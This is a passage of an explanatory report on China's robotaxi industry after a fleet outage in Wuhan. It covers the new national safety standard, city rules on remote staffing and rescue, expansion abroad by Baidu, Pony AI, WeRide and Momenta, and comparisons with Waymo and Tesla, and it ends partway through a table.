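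For a newcomer, the cost of a pause depends mostly on whether it delays the launch. Caocao's production date stayed in 2027, so it probably paid little of that 48 million. A freeze lasting a year or more would have been far more expensive because it would have run into 2027, when Caocao expects its factory to start producing cars that cannot carry passengers without a driverless permit.

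## What do the new safety rules demand, and whom do they favor?

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 4 vehicles takes effect on July 1, 2027. Its June draft reportedly required cars to handle a lost connection on their own. Shenzhen has made it easier for companies to test and run driverless cars, while Shanghai has set minimum numbers of remote staff and a deadline for sending help to stranded cars. Large operators can spread the cost of safety files and testing over more vehicles, but their costs under the staffing rules rise with every car they add. The rules probably help carmakers most, including newcomers such as XPeng.

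### The national standard

Work on the standard began before the Wuhan outage. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), an article on a Malaysian car site, described a public draft on February 26, more than a month earlier. The outage may still have affected the final wording.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the industry ministry took comments on a nearly final version of the rules from June 17 to June 24. The standards authorities issued the final version on July 30, and the ministry announced it on August 4. The new mandatory standard builds on a voluntary one from 2024, according to *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026). Companies may not make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory standard, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online tracker of these rules.

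An automated driving system will have to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) lists the checks: reviews of how the manufacturer manages safety and of its safety documents, and tests by outside organizations on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The standard also defines when and how a car must perform a minimal-risk maneuver, which brings it to a safer state when it cannot continue normally.

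The provision most relevant to Wuhan covers communication failures. Under the June version, a car with an unstable connection or failed remote assistance must work out a reasonable response using its own systems rather than leave the problem to remote staff, according to 凤凰网's hundred-day commentary. The provision probably survived in some form, since TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text, but the ministry's announcement, as reported in *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, does not mention it. It is also unclear whether robotaxis already on the road will need upgrades.

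### A lost connection on an elevated road

If a robotaxi loses its link to remote staff while carrying a passenger in the middle lane of an elevated road, it can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake. Remote staff normally advise a car and do not control it directly, according to AVSC (2023), an American industry consortium, so the car loses only their advice.

A robotaxi's simplest response to a fault is to brake, stop in the lane and turn on its hazard lights. This takes little planning, but it relies on every driver behind to notice in time. At 60 kilometers per hour, a following car covers almost 17 meters a second. The passenger also has no safe way out. Stopping in the lane makes sense if the steering or sensors have failed, but it is a poor response to a lost connection alone.

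Alternatively, the car can slow down, move over when there is a gap, and stop on a shoulder or leave at the next exit. At 40 kilometers per hour, it would reach an exit two kilometers away in three minutes. During that time, it needs sensors that cover the lanes beside and behind it, enough onboard computing power, and a way to find the exit without downloading anything. A map stored in the car would be enough, as would cameras that can detect the road layout well enough.

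If a wider fault, such as a power failure, cuts the link, the car also needs backup power, steering and brakes. Jiangmen, a city near Guangzhou, already requires redundant systems that can bring a car to a minimal-risk state after a system fails or the car loses communications. Its revised rules took effect on September 25.

Engineers can test the maneuver by cutting the link on a closed track with other vehicles alongside, then repeating the test in simulation with different traffic and road layouts. A draft Beijing standard for closed-track tests has separate sections on minimal-risk strategies, driverless operation and communication between car and cloud, though the Wuhan outage involved all three at once.

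The Wuhan outage involved about 100 cars. A test with one car would not reveal whether dozens would head for the same exit and block it. The obvious way to check for this would be to simulate the whole fleet. 김 reports that China's safety standards are widening from the individual vehicle to the city's whole traffic system.

### Shenzhen lets in more driverless cars

Shenzhen's legislature passed its revised regulation on May 25, during the freeze, and it took effect on July 1. Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls it the first major revision of China's earliest local law on autonomous vehicles. The text in Shenzhen's official gazette allows Level 4 cars to run without a driver, but only on roads and in areas the traffic police designate. The city may also open whole districts, or eventually all of Shenzhen, to testing and commercial pilots.

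Two other provisions reduce the work of entering Shenzhen. Officials are to support batch testing of cars that share a model, architecture and driving system, which mostly helps companies adding many identical cars. A company that has tested a car elsewhere in China can submit those results when it applies to do the same tests in Shenzhen. This is more useful to a newcomer such as Momenta, which already had permits in three other cities.

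Caocao may find it harder to deploy its planned Eva Cab in Shenzhen. The regulation still requires Level 4 cars to have a manual driving mode and the controls for it, so the Eva Cab would need to qualify for an exception for "special types or uses."

Shenzhen was preparing to ease access long before the Wuhan outage. Its transport bureau began revising the city's separate road-testing rules in October 2024 after comparing them with those of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The bureau noted that Chinese cities had opened about 9,800 kilometers of road to fully driverless cars by the end of that year and issued more than 710 driverless permits. *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing* (Greg, 2025) described the resulting draft, and the final rules took effect on June 1, 2026. Competition between cities explains these changes better than the outage does.

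The regulation is looser on lost connections than the June version of the national standard. After a fault, a Level 4 car must automatically turn on its hazard lights and drive to a place where it does not block traffic, *or* take measures such as slowing down or getting remote assistance. A company could argue that a car complies if it slows down and calls for help, even though remote help cannot reach a car that has lost its connection.

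Shenzhen requires manufacturers and sellers to provide prompt technical help or rescue when a passenger asks for it in a serious emergency. A company that still has no such service after a warning faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The fine is small for Baidu, but the rule requires the help that some passengers in Wuhan lacked.

### Remote staff and rescue crews

Shanghai's new measures, in force since October 30, are stricter about staffing. According to the tracker, if a driverless test or demonstration car cannot continue, the operator must send staff to the scene within 15 minutes of the failure. The tracker's author compiled it with the help of language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

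The deadline is for sending staff, who may take much longer to arrive. An operator still needs crews on standby across its service area. A large fleet can share these crews on an ordinary day, when only one or two cars break down. If 100 cars stopped at once, the operator would need enough people to send to every car.

Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer for every driverless car in testing or demonstration. The officer monitors the car from elsewhere and can step in. With approval, one officer may monitor up to three cars, which is also the limit in Jiangmen. Pony AI has said that its daily operations need only three people for every 100 robotaxis. Even at three cars per officer, Shanghai's rule would require 34 remote officers on duty for 100 cars, though the two figures may cover different jobs.

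The ratio of remote officers to cars could decide whether a robotaxi makes money. If a car works two shifts a day and an officer costs 300 yuan per shift, one officer per car would cost 600 yuan a day. That is far more than the average of 338 yuan a day that each of Pony AI's Shenzhen cars earned in February. One officer for every three cars would cost 200 yuan a day per car, still more than half of that revenue.

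Shanghai's monitoring rules also limit the commercial value of a car that can drive offline. Operators must continuously send driving data to a city platform, which the consultation draft assigned to monitor vehicles. If the transmission fails, they must suspend operations until they fix the problem. A fleet that could pull over safely in a network failure would avoid blocking roads but still lose fares.

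After certain serious events, operators must stop immediately, report within 24 hours and submit an analysis within five days. These include airbag deployments, injuries and events with "major social impact". An outage like Wuhan's would probably qualify because of its social impact.

National monitoring will take longer. The industry ministry is drafting a mandatory standard for how cars and company platforms send data on safety events to a national supervision platform. The project received its official number on September 30 and is scheduled to take 18 months, until the end of March 2028.

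### Large fleets, newcomers and carmakers

Testing rules issued in May by Pingshan, a Shenzhen district, favor larger fleets because companies can spread some of the required mileage over more cars. A company generally needs 15,000 kilometers of local road testing for each vehicle configuration before it can start driverless tests, then 8,000 kilometers of driverless testing before it can start driverless demonstrations. Each car must then complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of driverless demonstration before it joins a first driverless commercial pilot. The table assumes that a company uses one configuration, does the 8,000 kilometers once for the whole fleet, and chooses the 1,000-kilometer option.

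| Fleet | Shared testing | Demonstration by all cars | Total per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cars | 23,000 km | 10,000 km | 3,300 km |
| 100 cars | 23,000 km | 100,000 km | 1,230 km |
| 1,000 cars | 23,000 km | 1,000,000 km | 1,023 km |

The small fleet drives about three times as far per car as the larger one, but a newcomer with working technology could still meet the first threshold easily. The rules let up to five matching cars pool their distance for that threshold, so five cars each driving 200 kilometers a day would meet it in 15 days.

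Jiangmen's requirements for paid driverless services favor established operators more clearly. An applicant needs at least 20 test or demonstration plates or vehicle registrations in China, 200,000 kilometers of road testing and 100,000 kilometers of demonstration driving. For a passenger service, it must also have carried 10,000 passengers in demonstrations. Twenty cars, each completing WeRide's average of 21 orders a day, would carry that many in about 24 days, even with one passenger per trip. XPeng had completed only about 2,000 internal test orders by late October, so it would have to build up a service elsewhere first.

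The national standard adds costs that depend little on fleet size, such as the safety file and outside tests. Nobody has published an estimate of these costs. If compliance cost 50 million yuan, that would be about 18,000 yuan per car for Pony AI's September fleet and 200,000 yuan per car for Caocao's December fleet.

That comparison overstates Caocao's disadvantage, because the standard places its duties on vehicle manufacturers and also covers Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Carmakers such as Geely and XPeng could use much of the same safety organization for robotaxis and for Level 3 cars sold to private buyers. Pony AI and WeRide cannot do this on their own, though the carmakers that build their robotaxis could share the work. Newcomers may also benefit from the timing, because Caocao and Momenta plan to introduce purpose-built robotaxis in 2027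 and can design them to meet the standard, while established operators may have to upgrade older models.

Liability could offset some of the carmakers' advantage. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a registered Level 4 car is responsible for traffic violations and pays for damage when the car is at fault, but can claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the damage. A draft revision of the national Road Traffic Safety Law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations while the automated system is on. XPeng wants partners to run its large fleets, so under the draft it would be responsible for violations by cars it had already sold. The draft had its first reading on August 25 and is not yet law.

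### Should one company's failure stop everyone?

WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, warned in May against blanket crackdowns and called for safety rules modeled on aviation, according to Caixin Global. He also expected the restrictions to be brief and the government to keep supporting the industry.

After a plane crash, regulators usually ground only the aircraft that might crash for the same reason. In 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they grounded only that model. The equivalent after Wuhan would have been to stop Apollo Go's cars, find out why they froze, and restrict other companies only if their cars had the same weakness.

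WeRide stood to gain from this approach, since its own cars had not failed and it wanted to add more, but there is still a good argument for it. If every operator loses access to permits after one company's failure, a company that has spent more on safety gets no benefit from that spending, and competitors cannot prevent the next freeze by improving their own cars.

The three ministries ordered an industry-wide review to improve safety oversight, and they had reasons to look beyond Baidu. Hello's accident in Zhuzhou had happened only months earlier. Waymo's cars had also stopped in place during the San Francisco power cut, which suggested that the problem was not limited to Apollo Go's software. In April, regulators could not safely assume that Pony AI's or WeRide's cars would behave better than Baidu's without a connection.

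These are good reasons to inspect every company, but weaker reasons to withhold permits from all of them until the whole review ends. Regulators could have let each company resume expansion once it had shown that its cars pull over safely without a connection. The ministries have not publicly explained why they didn't.

Han's approach also depends on a public account of what caused a failure, and China has not yet provided one for the Wuhan outage. Without it, other operators cannot check their cars for the same fault, and passengers have to take each company's word that its cars are different. A mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders took effect in January 2026, and Shenzhen requires cars to save at least 90 seconds of data from before a crash or fault. These rules improve the data available to investigators, but neither requires the authorities to publish what they find.

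The draft traffic law would support more targeted action by letting authorities order a manufacturer to suspend an automated driving system that poses a safety risk. But it might not prevent another general freeze, because cities would still control permits for tests and pilot programs. For now, regulators are still checking the whole industry. On August 27, four agencies began a one-year nationwide campaign on vehicle quality, which includes checking whether manufacturers have adequately tested their automated driving functions and kept complete logs.

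## Did Chinese operators keep expanding abroad?

Chinese robotaxi companies kept expanding abroad after the Wuhan outage, and there is no public sign that any of them lost a foreign permit or partner because of it. Within five months, even Baidu had won permission to run cars without drivers in Switzerland and Hong Kong. Its London tests began about four weeks later than Uber had planned, though neither company has blamed the outage. Most of the main projects were under way before the permit freeze, so the freeze explains little of the expansion.

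### What had started where

Companies use "launch" to mean anything from a first test drive to a paid ride with nobody at the wheel. The table lists the most advanced projects first and ends with agreements that have not yet led to any cars on the road.

| Place | Company | Partner | Stage reached | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Baidu | Uber | Paid driverless service | Announced April 1 |
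| Abu Dhabi and Dubai | WeRide | Uber | Passenger service, including driverless cars | About 600 cars in the Middle East by October 31 |
| Zagreb | Pony AI | Verne, Uber | Paid service, then driverless trial for invited passengers | April 8, then September |
| Singapore and canton of Zurich | WeRide | Grab, Swiss Federal Railways | Passenger service | Running by November |
| Hong Kong | Baidu | None named | Driverless tests | Under way by August 18 |
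| Eastern Switzerland | Baidu | PostBus | Tests with safety drivers, permit for driverless service | June 1, then June 12 |
| London | Baidu | Uber, Lyft | Tests with safety drivers | July 28 |
| Manchester | Pony AI | Uber | Road tests | Under way by November 18 |
| Germany | Momenta | Uber, in Munich | Nationwide test permit | Reported July 30 |
| Madrid | WeRide | Uber, AVOMO | Test permit, mapping | September |
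| Kazakhstan | Baidu and Pony AI, separately | Turlov, and inDrive with Nvidia | Memoranda | Reported August 18 and November 18 |

Outside China, paid driverless service was still limited to the Gulf. The European projects were small, even where passengers could already book a ride. In the Furttal, a valley near Zurich where WeRide supplies the cars, passengers booked about 100 rides in the first month (Rychlewska, 2026, *Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten*). WeRide says one of its cars in China completes that many in five days.

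### Baidu's foreign projects after Wuhan

Apollo Go's paid driverless service in Dubai was announced the day after its cars stopped in Wuhan. Baidu must have prepared the launch well before the outage, so the timing isn't evidence of how Dubai reacted. The service continued, and Baidu reported in August that passengers could book it through Uber's app as well as Apollo Go's. 杨 reports that Apollo Go widened the operating area and doubled the Dubai fleet in the third quarter, but doesn't give the number of cars. A small fleet is easy to double, but officials who feared that all the cars might stop at once would probably not have wanted more of them.

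By August 18, Baidu had Hong Kong's first permits for fully driverless tests, the kind of operation that had failed in Wuhan, and its Apollo Go service was using them on Airport Island. Baidu has tested in Hong Kong since getting the city's first pilot permit in November 2024. On February 23, five weeks before the outage, the Transport Department opened a route linking the airport with the town of Tung Chung. Gasgoo's *Apollo Go Connects Hong Kong Airport Island to Tung Chung Across Districts* counts this as the fifth expansion of the tests.

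As of June, Baidu had 50 of the 63 self-driving vehicles with pilot permits in Hong Kong, according to The Standard's *Autonomous vehicles move closer to wider use in Hong Kong*. Operating in Hong Kong is useful practice for London, where traffic also drives on the left.

The Swiss project is AmiGo, a shared taxi service that Apollo Go is developing with PostBus, the Swiss postal service's bus operator. On June 12, about ten weeks after the outage, Baidu announced that Switzerland's Federal Roads Office had given the project a special permit for driverless operation. Electrek (2026) reports that the permit covers 80 square kilometers across three eastern cantons. La Télé's *CarPostal autorisée à lancer des taxis autonomes en Suisse orientale* (2026) reports that the area is rural and has poor public transport, and that regular service with 25 cars is due to begin in 2027.

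In November, five months after getting the permit to run without drivers, AmiGo was not yet using it and was still testing with safety drivers. On November 10, a reversing vehicle touched one of its cars while a safety driver was steering it manually. Someone was injured, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing vehicle touched an AmiGo test vehicle*. Because the car was being driven manually, the accident is weak evidence about Baidu's software.

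London is the only place with a visible delay. When Uber and Lyft announced their partnerships with Baidu in December 2025, Uber said it would begin its pilot in the first half of 2026. Lyft said only that it would test a few dozen cars during 2026 and later expand to hundreds, as UKTN's *Chinese-made robotaxis coming to UK via Uber and Lyft partnerships* (2025) reported. Road tests began on July 28, 2026, in Brent, a borough in northwest London, with safety operators on board. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) describes the test fleet.

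That was four weeks after Uber's deadline and well within Lyft's. If Uber's "pilot" meant carrying passengers, the delay is much longer, because public rides are now planned for 2027. British regulators or Baidu may have wanted more time after Wuhan, but a delay of a few weeks is also ordinary for a service that needs several approvals. The planned date for public rides did not change between July and October, although EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) notes that it depends on regulators and that no launch date is confirmed.

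Baidu's memorandum with Turlov Private Holding in Kazakhstan commits the two companies only to exploring a service together. It shows that a new partner was willing to be associated with Apollo Go after the outage, but Turlov risked very little by signing it.

### How foreign officials responded

During a media test ride in mid-2026, reporters in Hong Kong asked Iris Wong, a Baidu project manager, why the company had not publicly addressed the Wuhan outage and how it would prevent a similar one in Hong Kong. She declined to comment.

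Hong Kong officials did not seem alarmed. Derek Chung, an engineer at the Transport Department, told reporters that trials in the city had covered more than 240,000 kilometers and were running generally smoothly. A government working group is now preparing for commercial permits. It would have good reason to ask Baidu the same question again, since a commercial fleet would be larger and use busier roads than the test cars on Airport Island.

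Switzerland has the most detailed conditions. Syrytczyk writes in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London* that all of AmiGo's remote operators must work in Switzerland and hold Swiss driving licenses. PostBus owns the cars and the data they collect, has full control of operations, and is allowed to take the cars apart to look for a "kill switch", a hidden way to disable them remotely.

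The Swiss framework behind these conditions predates the Wuhan outage. On December 19, 2025, the Federal Roads Office (ASTRA) issued its directives on approving areas for driverless vehicles, *Weisungen über die Genehmigung von Einsatzbereichen für führerlose Fahrzeuge*, to implement a December 2024 ordinance on automated driving. Officials may have applied the rules more carefully after the outage, but they have not publicly said so.

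The conditions would also do little to help if a car lost its connection, because an operator in St. Gallen would be as unable to reach it as one in Beijing. The service's small size is better protection. If all 25 cars stopped at once, there would be about one for every three square kilometers of countryside, which is much easier to deal with than a hundred stopped on a big city's expressways.

No regulator in Dubai, Hong Kong, Switzerland or Britain is publicly known to have cited the Wuhan outage when granting, delaying or limiting a permit. Regulators often question companies in private, so the outage may still have influenced their decisions. Any influence was too small to stop Baidu from getting permits.

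### Security and data objections

British politicians were already objecting to Chinese robotaxis before the outage, for other reasons. In The House's *Who's Behind The Wheel Of Self-Driving Taxis?* (2026), the Labour MP Alex Sobel worries that passengers' personal information could reach the Chinese state, which might use it against dissidents from Hong Kong, Tibet or Xinjiang living in Britain. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, wants to block any pilot that uses Chinese technology. The Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse and others want the government to prove first that there is no risk to national security or public safety.

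They also had in mind a recent case in Oslo, where a security check in late 2025 found that 300 electric buses made by the Chinese company Yutong were sending data back to China. The Norwegian operator cut off this access and said it had dealt with the possibility that Yutong could disable the buses remotely. Sobel thinks kill switches are a sensible safeguard for any AI-powered device, provided that the government of the country where the device operates controls them.

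Alessandro Arduino, a lecturer at King's College London, told The House that he is more concerned about whether the companies can keep their data safe from malicious outsiders than about a kill switch. Uber said it works only with partners that meet its standards and comply with the law on safety, security and privacy. Baidu did not comment but has previously denied links to the Chinese state and military.

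After the Wuhan outage, critics could point to an example of a whole fleet stopping in traffic. Syrytczyk, who works at the Institute for Driverless Transport, a British think tank, cites the outage to argue that robotaxis are risky because a city's whole fleet runs on largely the same software. One bad update or cyberattack could make all the cars behave dangerously at once.

He gets some facts wrong. He refers to hundreds of cars and a "cybersecurity incident", but the best-sourced figure is about 100, and the Wuhan police described a system failure. Nobody has published evidence of an attack. His argument still holds, because an accidental fault can stop a fleet as completely as a deliberate shutdown, but it also applies to American and British robotaxis. The fear that someone could order a stop on purpose is specific to Chinese ones, and the Wuhan outage provides no evidence about that.

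Syrytczyk would prefer London to have something like the Swiss arrangement. Apollo Go has promised to store its British service data in the UK, but he points out that this does not determine who can send new software to the cars. Lyft announced that Apollo Go will provide "comprehensive technical support", a phrase that does not specify how much control Apollo Go will keep.

The London tests went ahead despite the objections, with cars on the road by the end of July. The British government had promised "rigorous safety and cyber-security assessments" of every proposed deployment, and it can still withdraw approval. In 2020 it ordered telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. A similar order would hurt Baidu far more once it had hundreds of cars in London than it would now.

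### Pony AI, WeRide and Momenta

WeRide gets almost half of its revenue from abroad. In the third quarter, it reported foreign revenue of 146.9 million yuan (US$21.9 million), up 171.5% from a year earlier. That growth rate implies foreign revenue of about 54 million yuan a year earlier, or 32% of the total. Revenue in China also grew, by about 49%, so the company was not just replacing lost business at home.

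WeRide's robotaxis now cover the main parts of central Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and the company aims to cover both city centers completely by the end of the year. It says it has more driverless cars on Uber than any other company outside the United States.

WeRide calls its Spanish permit the country's first national "operating" permit for Level 4 passenger cars, but according to the same results, it authorizes testing, and the company has only begun to map the Madrid area. WeRide says it operates in 13 countries and holds permits in nine, but its permit count doesn't distinguish test permits like this one from permits to run a paid service.

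Pony AI opened its service in Zagreb on April 8, eight days after the Wuhan outage. In September it began driverless trips there for invited passengers, which it describes as a first in Europe. In its third-quarter results, Pony AI reported more than 200,000 kilometers and "thousands" of rides in Zagreb by October 31. If that means fewer than 10,000 rides, the service averaged under 50 a day, about as many as two of the company's Shenzhen cars completed per day in February. The cars would also have driven more than 20 kilometers per ride, so much of the distance was probably testing or driving without passengers.

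杨 reports that Pony AI and Uber intend to put more than 2,000 robotaxis in five European cities, and that Pony AI's plans with all its foreign partners total more than 4,000. Pony AI had 2,768 cars worldwide at the end of September.

Accounts differ on how firm the larger number is. 杨 writes that Uber and other partners have committed to deploying the 4,000 cars. In its own results, Pony AI describes them as a pipeline for which agreements are still being negotiated. The company's more cautious wording is more likely to be exact because it comes from a stock-exchange filing.

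Momenta's German permit is unusual because it covers urban roads throughout the country. *Momenta secures nationwide permit for L4 testing on German urban roads* (Monika, 2026) explains that the company can now test in any German city without repeating the full approval process. But in China, it needs a separate permit for each city. *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany* (Huang, 2026) reports that no other Chinese company has a similar permit.

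The permit does not allow a commercial service. According to The Next Web (2026), Momenta needs further approvals before it and Uber can offer driverless rides in Munich, where Uber was only starting its program in June. The German regulator approved the tests less than four months after the Wuhan outage, which suggests it judged Momenta separately from Baidu.

### Did the freeze push companies abroad?

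The freeze is unlikely to have caused the foreign expansion, because it became public only on April 29. It does give companies a reason to send cars abroad, since they cannot add them at home.

Baidu had its Hong Kong permit in 2024. It agreed with Lyft in 2025 to bring Apollo Go to several European cities, and both London partnerships date from the same year, according to Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London*. In March 2026 Pony AI was already aiming for more than 20 cities by the end of the year, about half of them outside China. Its Zagreb service opened three weeks before the freeze became public. PostBus began road tests in Switzerland on June 1, too soon after the freeze for it to have prompted the project.

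The freeze could have influenced later decisions, such as the Kazakh memoranda, the Madrid project or the size of Pony AI's agreements with Uber. It may also have made companies more eager to ship finished cars to foreign partners while Chinese cities were not approving new robotaxis. Pony AI had begun such deliveries by the end of June, but it has not published a separate count of its foreign fleet, so outsiders cannot tell whether deliveries sped up in May.

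WeRide's fleet numbers don't fit well with the idea that the freeze turned it away from China. Its Middle East fleet grew by half from August to October, when some Chinese cities were issuing permits again, but its fleet elsewhere also grew by around 300 cars. The freeze may have contributed to some of this growth, since orders can take months to become cars on the road. But a company turning away from China would probably not have kept adding so many cars outside the Middle East.

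WeRide and Pony AI can also grow abroad without taking much money from their Chinese fleets, because their partners there pay for the cars. WeRide's partners also pay for most of the operations, while WeRide provides the driving technology and remote support. Both companies still have to divide their engineers' and managers' time between China and foreign markets.

### Higher fares and what the partners keep

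Higher fares are a better explanation, and Pony AI says it is concentrating on markets where fares are high. Its rides in Shenzhen bring in about 15 yuan (US$2.20) each. If a ride in a rich city cost 100 yuan and the Chinese company received 30% after the app and the car's owner took their shares, it would earn 30 yuan, twice as much as in Shenzhen, without having paid for the car.

WeRide's results fit this reasoning. The company earned more than 90% of its third-quarter robotaxi revenue abroad, at least 90 million yuan. Divided among about 500 cars, roughly the size of its Middle East fleet at the time, that is almost 2,000 yuan per car per day, nearly six times what Pony AI earned per car in Shenzhen in February.

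The comparison is too favorable because some of that money probably didn't come from fares. WeRide's product revenue rose 71.9% in the quarter to 136 million yuan, 凤凰网 reports. If partners bought 150 robotaxis at 250,000 yuan each, those sales would account for about 38 million of the 90 million yuan. WeRide would have to sell more cars to earn that 38 million again.

Pony AI faces the same problem. Products rose to 46.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, from 39.3% a year earlier, mainly because it delivered more cars to partners, according to 虎嗅网. It also charges partners a technology fee throughout each car's life, which should bring in steadier income. But if a partner's cars do not get enough ride orders, the partner may stop buying cars, decline to renew its license and have little revenue to share.

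The partners also control much of the relationship with passengers. In London, Lyft will run the booking platform and day-to-day operations, and Baidu will supply the cars and technical support. In Zagreb, passengers book through Uber or Verne, a Croatian company that puts its own brand on the service. This may reassure people who would hesitate to ride in a Chinese robotaxi, as Syrytczyk argues, but it also helps the partner change suppliers without losing customers.

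Uber is in the strongest position because it works with Baidu, Pony AI, WeRide and Momenta. If one of them had an outage in Europe like the one in Wuhan, Uber could send its passengers to a competitor's cars or to human drivers. In Dubai, Apollo Go has kept its own app alongside Uber's, so it could still reach passengers if the partnership ended.

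## How do the Chinese operators now compare with Waymo and Tesla?

Waymo gives far more rides than any Chinese operator that publishes a count. In mid-November it completed more than half a million trips a week, while Baidu's Apollo Go averaged about 77,000 a week in the second quarter. The gap was much smaller in March and widened mostly because Baidu lost rides, since Waymo's ridership in California also dipped during China's permit freeze. Tesla grew fastest, from a few dozen cars without a safety driver in May to a total fleet of over 1,300 in December, though some of those cars may still have staff inside.

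### The latest figures

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf). Waymo's ride figure covers only trips on surface streets and comes from a company statement in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). The Tesla count in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public records with riders' sightings. *Austin's Robotaxi Ramp-Up*, by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, lists the cities.

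| | Robotaxis | Rides | Places | Cost of a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 4,000 (October) | over 500,000 a week, fully driverless (November) | 15 US cities (November) | not published |
| Tesla | over 1,300, with and without safety drivers (December 2) | not published | 6 US cities without a safety driver (September) | $29,990 sale price (November) |
| Baidu | no recent count | about 77,000 a week, fully driverless (Q2) | 30 cities, including tests (October) | about $30,000 (2024) |
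| Pony AI | 2,768 produced (September 30) | 23 per car per day in Shenzhen (February) | 7 in mainland China, including tests (November) | under $34,000 (target for mid-2027) |
| WeRide | over 2,300 (October 31) | 21 per car per day in China (Q3) | 13 countries, including tests (Q3) | not published |

The city counts are the least comparable figures. Baidu's 30 cities include places where it only tests, while Waymo's count covers places where it carries passengers. Waymo's count also varies between two articles published on the same day. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives 15 cities, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13 operating areas.

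Waymo's cars don't seem to be much busier than Chinese ones. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a September 1 Bloomberg estimate that Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California that month, according to state utilities commission data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is at most 24 rides per car per day, close to the averages that Pony AI and WeRide give for their Chinese cars.

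Herger asks in an article headline whether Waymo gives 4 million rides a month. The figure is probably too high, because with 4,000 cars Waymo would have to average about 33 rides per car per day.

Pony AI's robotaxi services brought in an estimated 48.5 million yuan in the third quarter. At 14.7 yuan a ride, its average in Shenzhen in February, that would be about 250,000 rides a week. The true number is probably lower, because some of the money likely came from partners' fees and from foreign cities with higher fares. Pony AI may still have overtaken Apollo Go, which gave fewer than a third as many rides in the second quarter.

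Waymo's cars also drive many of their miles without a rider. In California, the share was 47.9% in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have expanded its fleet faster than demand grew, used cars to prepare for new areas, or spread them inefficiently while freeway service was returning.

### Teslas with nobody supervising inside

Tesla does not publish how many of its robotaxis carry passengers without an employee in the car, but there were very few in the spring. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) found two vehicles operating in Houston in April. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up* put the total at 25 across three Texas cities, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) put it at 39 in mid-May. All three articles relied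 on data from Robotaxi Tracker.

Tesla now probably has between 500 and 1,300 robotaxis in service. The lower figure is based on riders' logs of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. By November 26, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas, and riders had logged 518 of them, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Some of the 518 may since have gone out of service, and riders may have missed others.

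The upper figure is Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet, including Model Y cars with safety drivers. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers in July, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Tracker* (2026). IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reports that Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run around the clock without safety staff in the driver's seat since November 11. An employee could still be in another seat.

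State registrations make Tesla's and Waymo's fleets look larger than they are, because a registered car may not have started carrying passengers. Tesla had about 314 driverless cars on the Texas register on September 1, according to 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), and 1,507 on November 17, when it passed Waymo's 1,321. Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had only around 500 cars in its four Texas cities on September 1.

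Tesla's factory could supply many more Cybercabs than the company is using. The Texas line has an installed capacity of over 125,000 a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. At that rate, the line could build 1,107 cars in just over three days, but Tesla's actual output may be far lower than its installed capacity.

The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin on September 3. EcoPortal's *Tesla supera los 300 Cybercabs en Austin* (2026) reported that by October 11 Tesla was claiming more than 300 in service there. The car now also operates in Dallas, and Tesla plans to introduce it in Miami on December 10. In 2027 Tesla will stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Texas to free up space for Cybercabs. It also plans a plant near Berlin that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year, starting in 2029.

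Tesla's unsupervised mileage has also grown quickly. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports about 380,000 miles by July 22, and the total was nearly 2 million by the end of September. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out that this may include supervised rides and testing. If it doesn't, Tesla's cars drove about 8 million unsupervised miles in nine weeks, four times their previous total. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

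### Did the Americans gain ground during the freeze?

The table compares each company's position in the spring with its latest comparable figure. WeRide is missing because there is no reliable count of its worldwide fleet for March.

| | Spring | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, weekly rides in California | 330,400 (peak in April) | 357,000 (September) | +8% |
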